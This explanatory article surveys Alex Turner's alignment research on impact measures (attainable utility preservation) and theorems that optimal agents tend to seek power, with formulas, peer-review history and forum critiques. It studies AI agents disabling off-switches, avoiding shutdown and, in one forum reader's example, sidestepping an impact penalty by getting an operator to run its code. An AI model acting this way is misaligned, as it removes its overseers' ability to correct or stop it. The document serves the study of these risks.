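# Alex Turner's research on side effects and power-seeking, on forums and at machine learning conferences

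## What did Alex Turner publish, and where?

Alex Turner is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Between 2018 and 2022, as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, he worked on two problems: how to stop an AI agent from causing unintended damage, and whether gaining power would be useful to agents with almost any goal. He published most of this work both as illustrated forum posts and as conference papers. The posts appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much of the early debate about alignment took place. The papers appeared mainly at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest academic conferences in machine learning.

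Turner began his doctorate in autumn 2016, switched to alignment research in 2018 and finished in 2022. He then became a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, where he had interned, and by November 2023 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He left in 2026 after Google signed an AI agreement with the Pentagon. That July, he explained why in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) and wrote that he was unemployed. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) described him as a former DeepMind scientist and mentioned no new employer.

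### States, rewards and policies

Both lines of work use the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. For example, the agent might be a cleaning robot in the hallway of a flat. A state records where the robot is and what condition the flat is in, and the actions are moves in each direction. The reward function assigns a number to each state, such as 1 for reaching the dirty kitchen, where the job ends, and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible under the given reward function.

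"Most reward" needs some way to compare early rewards with late ones. The usual device is a discount rate, γ, a number between 0 and 1: a reward that arrives after t steps counts for γ to the power t of its face value. The optimal value of a state s under a reward function R is then the largest discounted total that any policy π can expect to collect from there:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

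Suppose the robot can reach the kitchen in two steps if it squeezes past a vase and knocks it over, or in four steps if it goes around. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the short route has a value of 0.81 and the detour about 0.66. The reward function doesn't account for the vase, so the optimal policy takes the short route and breaks it. The broken vase is a side effect, which is a change to the surroundings that the task did not require and the designers did not want.

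*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) starts from the problem that rewarding a task may be easy, while penalising every possible bad side effect is hard. A designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to think of scratched tables, wet carpets and everything else that can go wrong in a flat. Turner wanted one general penalty to replace this long list. Researchers call such a penalty an impact measure. It scores how much an action changes things, and the designer subtracts that score from the reward. Turner's version, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals.

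Turner, who posts under the name TurnTrout, introduced AUP on the forums in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). The first conference paper on the method was *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), with experiments in small grid worlds. Another 2020 paper, written with Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli, Turner's doctoral supervisor, tested the method in large, randomly generated levels that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Turner also wrote *Reframing Impact* (2019), a sequence of fifteen posts, with hand-drawn pictures, about why some events strike people as a big deal and others do not.

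The same robot can illustrate the power-seeking work, which addresses a different question. In this example, the robot can end up in the kitchen, the bedroom or the study, or switched off. All four endings are equally quick to reach, and all are permanent. Instead of a cleaning task, the robot has a reward function that gives each ending a random reward, drawn in the same way for all four, so each is equally likely to be the best. Being switched off is therefore best for a quarter of the reward functions. For the other three quarters, an optimal robot avoids being switched off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

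This is a toy case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. Steve Omohundro proposed an informal version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Other researchers replied that a trained agent need not share the human appetite for power. Turner thought mathematics could settle part of the dispute. He set out a first theory in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), a forum post with Logan Smith, who posts there as Logan Riggs. The conference version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), proves that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make power-seeking optimal for most reward functions. A year later, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extended the argument from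 optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions.

Turner's work on side effects and his work on power-seeking both depend on the value that an agent could get from a state if it had some other goal. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises changes in that value for a few auxiliary goals. The power-seeking theory averages it over a wide range of goals to measure how much power a state offers.

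Turner brought them together in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He asks whether, without a full solution to the alignment problem, we can build capable agents that have limited impact on the world and do not seek power on their own. The AUP results offer some hope, since the agents behaved cautiously in the grid worlds and the Game of Life levels, but the theorems are a warning. In the abstract, Turner concludes from them that an agent would "very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with human ones. That goes a step beyond the mathematics. A theorem about most reward functions can be used to forecast a real agent's behaviour only if training picks goals in something like the way the theorem counts them, and a designer who trains a system for a purpose is not choosing its goals at random.

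### How each venue judges work

NeurIPS reviews papers before publishing them. Authors submit their papers once a year, without their names, and several anonymous reviewers comment on and score each one. The authors reply, and the reviewers may change their minds. A senior reviewer then writes a meta-review summarizing the case and recommending acceptance or rejection. A minority of accepted papers receive a spotlight, a distinction above an ordinary poster. In computer science, acceptance at such a conference is as significant as publishing a journal article is in other fields. AIES, the smaller conference on AI, ethics and society that accepted the first AUP paper, also uses peer review.

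Once NeurIPS has accepted a paper, the conference has finished with it. Nobody goes back a year later to ask whether the reviewers were right. (A Test of Time award picks out a very few papers after about a decade.)

On the forums, an established user publishes at once, and anyone with an account can then judge the post in public. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a three-minute read that Turner posted on 1 October 2019, is a typical example. It drew 19 comments, some from people using their full names and others from people using pseudonyms. Seven were Turner's own. Readers vote on comments as well as posts, and scores on these comments ranged from minus 3 to 17. The post itself had 67 points on LessWrong and a separate score of 22 on the Alignment Forum, which has a narrower membership.

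In the index of *Reframing Impact*, the power-seeking post has 160 points and 39 comments, while the eight posts listed around it have between 45 and 97 points. Readers clearly cared about it most, but votes measure how much they liked or valued a post and don't show how many of them checked the mathematics.

Unlike NeurIPS, LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users criticise posts from an earlier year again and vote on which deserve a place in a "best of" collection. One user wrote a largely negative assessment of *Towards a New Impact Measure* for the 2018 collection, and remarked that outside reviews matter because authors may misjudge their own work. Turner had already posted his own review of it, which that user also read as negative.

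Turner completely rewrote the power-seeking post for the review of 2019 posts, as he announced in *2019 Review Rewrite*. He thanked six people for comments on the new text, including Omohundro, whose conjecture had prompted the work. At NeurIPS, by contrast, authors don't choose their reviewers or know who they are.

arXiv falls between the forums and the conferences. It is a public archive of preprints, which are papers released without waiting for peer review. Moderators screen out unsuitable material but do not peer-review the rest. Authors can revise a preprint as often as they like, and the earlier versions stay available.

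### The publications in order

| Subject | Forum | arXiv preprint | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP in small grid worlds | *Towards a New Impact Measure*, September 2018 | February 2019 | *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, AIES, February 2020 |
| What impact is, explained informally | *Reframing Impact*, July 2019 to 2020 | – | – |
| AUP in larger environments | Summary post, December 2020 | June 2020 | *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, NeurIPS spotlight, December 2020 |
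| Power-seeking by optimal policies | *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, late 2019 | December 2019 | *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, NeurIPS spotlight, December 2021 |
| Power-seeking by other decision-makers | Announcement, early 2023 | June 2022 | *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, NeurIPS poster, late 2022 |
| Both lines together | – | *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, June 2022 | – (doctoral dissertation) |

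Turner described AUP on the forums about five months before the preprint came out and almost a year and a half before the work reached a conference. His post and preprint on power-seeking both came out in the last months of 2019, and the conference paper followed two years later. That is by far the longest gap between preprint and conference for any of the NeurIPS papers. The gap was six months for the Game of Life paper and about the same for the 2022 paper.

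The dates alone do not explain the two-year gap. NeurIPS has one deadline a year, so a paper that misses it or is rejected must wait a year to try again, and some of the time may have gone into improving the theorems. The argument was public throughout, so anyone working on alignment could read it, cite it and be persuaded by it well before NeurIPS reviewers approved it. This also weakened the submission's anonymity, since a reviewer who followed the forums would almost certainly have recognised whose paper it was.

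The forum post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, also changed. Turner rewrote it about a year after first posting it, when no conference had yet accepted the paper. At that time, the post's title had "Robustly" where it now has "Convergently". In May 2023 Turner added a warning at the top about how to read the post. The post is still dated 2019, but most of its current text is newer than the first preprint, so it is a poor guide to what the earliest commenters read.

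In 2022 Turner reversed his earlier order of publication and posted to the forum last. He and Tadepalli put the retargetability paper on arXiv in June, NeurIPS accepted it, and Turner announced it on the forum only after the conference. The central idea had already appeared there in an earlier post, *Satisficers Tend to Seek Power*, which used retargetability in its argument. Retargetability is the property that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect a decision-making procedure towards different outcomes.

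## What did conference review change in the work on side effects?

The NeurIPS reviews of Turner's 2020 paper led to public code, far less theory and a clearer account of the experiments, but they did not change the method, AUP. Most of the reviewers' objections were about how AUP computes its penalty and how much Turner had already tested it.

### How the penalty works

A simple impact measure compares the world before and after an action, so it penalizes an agent about as much for sliding a crate across the floor as for wedging it permanently into a corner. Turner decided to measure changes in what the agent could achieve instead. After sliding the crate, the agent can still do well at almost any goal that involves it, but once the crate is stuck, the agent can no longer achieve many of those goals.

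The calculation uses Q-values. The Q-value of an action a in a state s, under a reward function R, is the most discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the preprint of the AIES paper, compared each action with doing nothing, written ∅. They summed the differences over a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are other goals that serve only to compute the penalty:

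$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

They then divided by the total value of doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards would not matter, and subtracted the result from the task reward with a weight λ:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

With λ at zero the agent simply pursues its task, and a larger λ makes it more cautious.

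In this example with invented numbers, a person is about to press a robot's off-switch. If the robot does nothing, it will soon be off, and it can collect at most 2 more under one auxiliary reward function and 1 more under another. If it disables the switch, it could collect 8 and 7. The penalty before scaling is |8 − 2| + |7 − 1| = 12. Dividing by 2 + 1 gives 4, and multiplying by a λ of 0.5 gives 2. Suppose disabling the switch also finishes the robot's task, for a reward of 1. Its total for that move is 1 − 2 = −1, while letting the person press the switch scores 0.

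Disabling the switch makes the robot *better* at pursuing both auxiliary goals. A rule that penalized only lost abilities would therefore not penalize this, so the formula takes absolute values to penalize gains as well.

The auxiliary reward functions can be random. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the one its designers wanted but failed to write down. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Turner gave the intuition that a dead agent can't achieve any goal, and a faster one can probably do better at most goals. But when writing the first paper, Turner had no formal explanation of why random reward functions worked, and the search for one led to the power-seeking theorems.

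### Five small grid worlds

The AIES experiments used five tiny levels, each with one side effect to avoid. In three, the agent could reach its goal by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human or disabling its off-switch. In the fourth, it earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and the mistake was to put the vase back afterwards. The fifth tested whether the agent would needlessly stop a pallet on its way to a human.

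An ordinary learning agent failed the crate, human and off-switch levels. AUP passed all five levels with 30 random auxiliary reward functions, and five functions were enough in the crate level. But Turner and colleagues had given the successful agent a perfect model of its surroundings, which it used to plan nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch level.

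The failure comes from the delay before shutdown. Suppose there is a single auxiliary reward function, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount rate is 0.996, as in the experiments. If shutdown is two steps away, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. So the penalty is 1, when it should be about 250. The planning agent avoided this by simulating several steps of inaction after each action and comparing the values at the end.

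The tests also gave little reason to prefer random goals to the main rival method, relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Relative reachability failed two of the five levels, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass them all with AUP's other design choices. They thought AUP's advantage would be that it needs less computation, since relative reachability has to compare every pair of states.

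AUP compares each action with doing nothing *from that moment on*, a design choice with a known flaw. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised an example from the researcher Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, and Turner had no fix for the problem. In the example, an agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind is about to blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing means the vase breaks, so AUP counts closing the door as an impact and penalizes the agent for it.

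### Scaling up to SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley, in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), introduced the Game of Life levels that Turner later used, and wrote that AUP needed more research before it could handle such environments. A SafeLife level has billions of possible states, while the AIES levels had dozens. The agent earns its reward by building or removing certain cells. Damaging the fragile green patterns in its way does not affect that reward.

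Turner and colleagues could not give every state its own random reward, as they had in the grid worlds, because the agent would never have learned the values. Instead, they had the agent take random actions for 100,000 steps and trained a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress its observations into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward function. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward, then 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty switched on, without being told that green cells mattered.

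The baseline was an agent trained on the task reward alone, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used learning algorithm. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

| Task | What earns reward | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward, compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Building grey cells in marked areas | 28% | Higher |
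| append-still | The same, among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | The same, while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| prune-still-easy | Removing red cells | About 75% | About equal |

These results are good for a penalty built from one meaningless number, but uneven. Agents trained with a crude penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in append-still and prune-still-easy, though they earned less reward in both. In append-spawn, where the surroundings change by themselves, agents with the crude penalty usually earned no reward. More auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the grid worlds, but AUP did poorly in SafeLife with four or eight, a result that Turner and colleagues wrote had surprised them.

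### What the five reviewers found

In the public reviews, reviewers disagreed about how much Turner and colleagues' paper added. Reviewer 1 called it "ground-breaking", as the first strong result on side effects outside toy problems, and raised the score from 7 to 8 after the authors' reply. Reviewer 3 also raised the score and called the method the first scalable one of its kind. Reviewer 2 saw it as an existing technique applied in an existing environment, and Reviewer 5 said much the same. Both positions are defensible, since the formula was old but nobody knew before the experiment whether it would work in levels this large.

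Reviewer 2 noticed that the side-effect score for the standard AUP setting was almost zero in one chart but clearly not in another. The authors replied that the first chart showed only the final episode and the second showed a rolling average. Reviewer 2 also said that the supplementary code seemed only to plot data, so nobody could rerun the experiments.

Reviewer 3 checked the proofs and found that one line misapplied a proposition, though its conclusion still held, and that the proof of Theorem 3 had too little detail to verify. The theorems were meant to show that AUP's penalty is small for harmless moves and large for damaging ones. Reviewer 3 pointed out that the general upper limit on the "small" penalty was at least 20 for discount rates above 0.95, and that nothing showed that the "large" penalty was large. Reviewers 2 and 5 did not think the theory helped explain the experiments.

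The meta-review of Turner and colleagues' paper recommended acceptance and relayed a suggestion to drop the theory section. It also reported that all the reviewers agreed, after discussion, that the experimental results were significant and novel, although the published reviews from Reviewers 2 and 5 still contain their doubts about novelty.

The reviewers read the paper as it stood in June 2020, when the preprint came out. By October the authors had met most of the requests that needed only changes to the text and some that needed new experiments.

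| Request | Reviewer | October 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the test levels were new to the agent | 1 | Answered: agents were tested on their training levels |
| Try another learning algorithm | 1 | DQN added |
| Try several auxiliary reward functions | 1 | Tested with 2, 4 and 8 |
| Compare with reachability methods | 1 | Not done |
| Check the near-zero score | 2 | New results, averaged over the last 100 episodes |
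| Release the code | 2 | Link in the abstract |
| Give a fuller proof of Theorem 3 | 3 | Theorem removed |
| Discuss settings with no "do nothing" action | 3 | Brief mention under future work |
| Explain what the side-effect score means | 4 | Rule of thumb: about 4 points per disturbed pattern |
| Compare with other safe-learning methods | 5 | Cited, but not tested |

Only one proposition of the theory remained, in an appendix. It is modest, but a reader can check it in a few lines. If the agent can move with certainty between two states in at most k steps either way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the best achievable value under any reward function differs between those states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At the experiments' discount rate of 0.97, that bound is 1 for a single step and about 9 for ten steps. So AUP penalizes only lightly the changes that the agent can quickly undo.

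The revision also dropped PPO as the explanation for why AUP does worse as the number of training levels grows. Reviewer 3 had doubted that explanation, and PPO without the penalty showed no such decline. In October, Turner and colleagues suggested instead that a single number might not be enough to describe so many levels.

The paper omits one useful result. At Reviewer 1's suggestion, Turner and his coauthors used the task's own reward as the auxiliary reward function, and the agent caused about as many side effects as plain PPO. So although a single auxiliary goal can be enough to reduce side effects, not every goal works.

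### What forum readers asked instead

Forum readers mostly asked whether AUP would help with a far more capable agent. After Turner announced the SafeLife paper there in December 2020, one reader pointed out that an agent can preserve its own options while ruining everyone else's, and Turner agreed. Another worried that the autoencoder would miss small but very important changes, such as one death in a large population. Turner thought distance would be a bigger problem, since damage a mile away might not affect the auxiliary values.

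A reader commenting on an earlier post looked for ways around the penalty. Winning an operator's trust normally counts as a large gain in ability, because a trusted agent can get help with almost anything. But if the agent hands over the code it wants the operator to run before it wins the operator's trust, that trust is useful only for getting the code run, so the auxiliary values might barely change.

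Turner invited this sort of criticism in April 2019, when he posted the question *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. One person answered that an impact measure would probably be part of implementing a solution to alignment, but that working on it separately brought the solution no closer. Even the user who wrote a largely negative review of Turner's 2018 post said that the work had taken impact measures far beyond what had seemed possible.

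Schimpf and Fluri later made the most systematic critique in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, a forum post written after months of discussion at a research camp. They argued that AUP has to learn its auxiliary values by exploring, so it offers no protection the first time an agent acts in the real world. Reviewer 3 at NeurIPS had raised a related concern, doubting that a long period of random exploration would be practical. Schimpf and Fluri also objected that AUP doesn't distinguish good large effects from bad ones. They ran no experiments, and none of these forum discussions included a comparison of charts like Reviewer 2's or a check of the proofs like Reviewer 3's.

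The paper treats a reward function as the agent's goal. None of the five reviewers questioned this assumption, which Turner later saw as a serious mistake.

### Turner's verdicts on AUP

The October 2020 paper predicted that AUP would "continue to scale to useful applications". On the forum two months later, Turner was pleased with the results but "somewhat pessimistic" about using impact penalties on AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). On AXRP the following year, he gave a reason for his pessimism. If developers could set how much impact an AI was allowed to have, competition would push them to keep raising the limit, and eventually someone would raise it too far.

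In his June 2022 dissertation, Turner still presented AUP's results as a success. The same year, he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment". The two statements are compatible because the SafeLife results don't show that the penalty would restrain an agent clever enough to look for ways around it.

By October 2024 Turner's tone had softened. He was fond of the work but wrote that its suggested uses now "seem quaint". A robot that runs on a language model would hardly take "clean the room" so literally that it smashed the vases to save time, though it might still knock one over through clumsiness. Turner thought AUP might yet help train AI agents to check with their users before doing anything drastic, but added that just asking them to might be enough.

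## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and who found their faults?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. This result is narrower than the title suggests. Other alignment researchers found an error in Turner's first public account of the theorems, and a forum reader later disputed how many environments the corrected versions cover.

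### How to calculate POWER

Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, the first preprint of this work, defined power as the ability to achieve goals in general. He wrote the formal version in capitals. To calculate the POWER of a state, take many reward functions, find the best an agent could do from that state under each one, and average the results:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

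The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front turns a discounted total into a kind of average reward per step, so POWER stays between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A robot that has shut down stays off and collects the same reward R at every step, so the value of being off is R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R. The average of R is 1/2, so the shutdown state has POWER 1/2.

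Now the robot is in a hall that leads to a kitchen and a study, and it must stay for good in whichever room it enters. Under each reward function, it picks the room with the higher reward. By the same calculation, the hall's POWER is the average value of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3. With three rooms, its POWER would be 3/4, and with n rooms, n/(n + 1).

Having to wait lowers POWER. If the robot must spend one step in a corridor before it can choose among three rooms, the corridor's POWER is 1/2 + γ/4. This exceeds the hall's 2/3 only if γ is above 2/3, so which position has more POWER depends on how heavily the robot weights future reward.

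### What "most reward functions" means

Suppose the robot can either shut down or enter the hall, and that it cares only about its average reward in the long run. The reward for passing through the hall then makes no difference, because the robot collects it only once. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can go to the three endings in six orders:

| Off | Kitchen | Study | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
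| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Kitchen |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Study |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Study |

Avoiding shutdown is optimal in four of the six. Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. They shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many of the shuffled versions make each choice better. A choice is optimal for "most" reward functions if, whatever the original rewards, at least as many versions make it strictly better than the alternative as make it strictly worse, so an even split qualifies.

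The count gives every order the same weight, although someone who wants a robot to accept shutdown may choose an order from the top two rows. One forum critic objected that people who hear "most" think of a broad prior over everything the agent might want, and that counting within shuffled sets comes close to assuming the conclusion. They tried two ways of building such a prior, but neither gave a useful result.

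The count also depends on a symmetry in the environment. Swapping the rewards for "off" and the kitchen turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it. This works because the robot can reach either state with certainty and stay there forever.

Suppose instead that a robot must keep moving back and forth between the kitchen and the study to avoid shutdown, so it earns the average of their rewards. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, shutdown is best in four of the six orders, because a reward of either 10 or 9 for shutdown is higher than the average of the other two. There are still two rooms and only one way to be off, but the robot can no longer stay in the better room.

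### How Turner corrected the claim

In the original 2019 post, Turner stated without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. He based this partly on a result he had misinterpreted. Alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out the error, and Turner quickly amended the post and published an explanation.

The result was probably Theorem 49 of the preprint. In it, Turner compares how often an action is optimal with how much it contributes to the POWER of the starting state. An action's contribution comes only from the reward functions whose best path begins with that action. With uniform rewards, an action that contributes 100 times as much as another is at least 50 times as likely to be optimal. But an action contributes a lot mainly because it is optimal for many reward functions, so the theorem doesn't show that agents move towards the states with the most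 POWER.

Turner then considered whether the general claim might be true for some other reason, and found that it was false. Suppose the robot can go straight to the hall or stop first at a porch, where it can either stay for good or walk on to the hall. For a very patient robot, the porch has POWER 3/4, because from there it can settle in any of three places, while the hall has POWER 2/3. But going to the porch is optimal only for the third of reward functions that rate it highest. The rest rate one of the rooms highest, so the porch is a detour. Turner included an example with the same numbers in an appendix to a later version.

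The rewritten post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, includes a more surprising counterexample, in which rewards are skewed towards the high end and about 91% of reward functions favour a dead end over a state that still offers a choice. Turner attributes this to the route with the choice averaging the rewards of several states, which makes an exceptionally high return less likely. The same averaging affected the robot that had to keep moving between two rooms.

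By the time of this rewrite, Turner had spent several hundred hours extending the theorems and revising the paper. The new post gives conditions under which seeking power is more likely to be optimal. He also removed some proof sketches from a follow-up post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, because he had come to think the theorems for less uniform rewards would look different.

Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had criticized the term "instrumental convergence". He asked what was converging, since an optimal policy is not the result of any limiting process. Turner switched to "robustly instrumental" for a while. Shah and Critch became co-authors of the NeurIPS paper.

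The abstracts of the arXiv versions show how the main claim changed:

| Version | Main claim in the abstract |
|---|---|
| 2 | For a neutral class of reward distributions, optimal policies tend to seek power |
| 6 | There are sufficient conditions under which they do |
| 7 (June 2021) | Certain symmetries are sufficient, and where they exist, one should expect power-seeking under most prior beliefs about the reward function |
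| 8 | Where those symmetries exist, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power |

Version 7 was broader than version 6 in one respect, because counting shuffled versions removed the need to assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner did not expect that assumption to hold in realistic tasks.

The conclusions outside the abstract changed even more. In version 2, Turner wrote that optimal farsighted agents "will usually acquire resources" and that, in the real world, the optimal policies of most such agents would be malign. By version 7, the claim about resources had become a conjecture. The final text includes the caveats that trained agents are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

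### The forum dispute of 2021

These changes did not satisfy the forum user Ofer, who reported spending more than 40 hours reading, discussing and thinking about the paper. Ofer counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in version 7 but found no simple description of the environments it covered and no explanation of why that set mattered. Ofer also advised against using the paper for outreach.

To show why a description was needed, Ofer gave the example of a car on a one-way street. The car can stop for good at any point or drive on, and the last point stands for shutdown. Suppose there are five points and a very patient driver. At the first point, staying put keeps the most options open, but four of the five points lie ahead, so driving on is optimal for four-fifths of reward functions. Turner replied that most optimal policies still stop before the end. Both were right, because most reward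 functions favour driving towards the last point at first, but only a fifth make it the best.

Ofer then asked which condition of the theorems the street failed to meet. Turner gave a general criterion and conceded that the paper should have stated it. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. The second tends to be optimal, and to seek power, if

- the long-run outcomes available after the first action match some of those available after the second, and
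- the two sets of outcomes do not overlap.

They do overlap on the one-way street, because a driver who waits can still reach everything further along. Turner had focused on survival because it meets the criterion automatically (a dead agent can't do anything that a living one can), so he didn't have to use limited page space on the details.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, partly defended the paper. Shimi agreed that it did not formally define which environments it covered, but thought a definition was fairly easy to give: from the same state, one action must lead to more possible long-run behaviours than another. Shimi found this condition intuitive and thought it covered many of the real situations that worry people.

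Ofer replied that outcomes are harder to match when chance plays a part. In the paper's Pac-Man example, moving left runs Pac-Man into a ghost and ends the game, so under most reward functions it is optimal to avoid moving left. Turner and colleagues prove this by matching the game-over screen with one of the final states that Pac-Man could reach by staying alive. But if one ghost moves at random, no policy can reach any one of those states with certainty, because the ghost's position is part of the state. The game-over screen then has no state to match, so the proof doesn't work.

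The theorems don't prove that optimal players avoid random ghosts, though such players still might, since the theorems give sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. A player who can only reach a random mixture of endings is much like the robot that earns the average of two rooms, for which having more states available was not enough to make survival optimal. Ofer asked for an example where the main claim applied to an environment with randomness at every step. Turner's next reply was about a different example, a vase.

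In the paper, Turner and colleagues suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it reduces the agent's options. Ofer pointed out that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, another favours a broken one, and the rest are indifferent. Turner then narrowed the claim, saying that most agents would not break the vase immediately, though they might later. Ofer rejected that too, and they didn't reach agreement.

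In an earlier exchange, Ofer had argued that the results also depend on how one describes the environment. If each state includes a complete log of the agent's past actions, no two histories lead to the same state, and the possible futures form a tree that branches equally everywhere. With independent random rewards, every state then has the same POWER, including those in which the robot is in pieces, even though adding the log changes nothing else about the robot's situation.

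Turner accepted the mathematics but thought the log was unrealistic, because it would have to keep recording the agent's choices after the agent was destroyed. He also expected the goals people give AI systems to be much more structured than random preferences over such logs. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument depend on which goals are realistic, and counting shuffled rewards can't settle that.

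### Ngo's objection to optimal policies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had already questioned whether anyone should study optimal policies. Ngo wrote that an optimal human would probably be born knowing enormous amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what real people do. Ngo also knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft but could still say that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world.

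Turner compared his approach to physicists treating a cow as a sphere. He thought it was better to start with a simple model and then ask which differences from reality matter than to refuse to use one. Ngo answered that this model was more like giving the cow infinite weight, which would predict that the cow swallows the surrounding fabric of spacetime. He saw an optimal policy as a cheat sheet that happens to look like skill in very simple cases, not as a very high degree of skill.

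Turner replied that one can often rule out moves without knowing the best one. He couldn't predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Likewise, if most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, even an imperfect agent should notice this.

Ngo also argued that the goals an agent learns may differ greatly from the reward functions used in training. For example, neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules but bad at planning towards outcomes. In that case, agents could do well under almost any reward function without seeking power. Turner agreed that this point was important. He later added to the thread that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that not listening had been "a serious error".

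### From optimality to retargetability

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli no longer assume that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. Suppose Pac-Man can die now or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if a single rearrangement φ of the settings turns every choice of death into a choice of survival:

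$$p(\text{die}\mid\theta) > p(\text{live}\mid\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; p(\text{live}\mid\varphi\cdot\theta) > p(\text{die}\mid\varphi\cdot\theta)$$

Every setting that leads to death then has a partner that leads to survival, so at least as many settings favour survival as death. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour survival as death. For an agent that picks the highest reward, swapping death's reward with the cherry's or with the apple's gives two partners, hence the two-to-one result in the robot example. The argument depends only on how the choice changes with the setting, so it also works for an agent that always picks the *lowest* reward, and trivially for one that picks an ending at random. It fails for an agent that chooses death whatever the setting.

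Turner and Tadepalli also applied the idea to learning algorithms, using Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, can't get out of the first room, so the designer can't get it to collect items elsewhere by rewarding them. In this sense, it isn't retargetable. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms might switch from collecting a key in the first room to fetching a sword from another if the designer swapped the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will therefore tend to train agents that seek power.

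This partly answers Ngo's first objection, since the agent no longer has to be perfect. But the result depends on what the designer can retarget. Suppose a player in Montezuma's Revenge has five moves and will die unless it moves down. If the designer can redirect only its next move, the same counting argument favours the four moves that kill it. The argument favours survival only if the designer can redirect the agent between final outcomes and more of those outcomes require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli considered retargeting over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

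The theorems still give every setting equal weight. Turner and Tadepalli also could not see how to apply their main theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent can only partly observe, though such environments would describe the real world more naturally.

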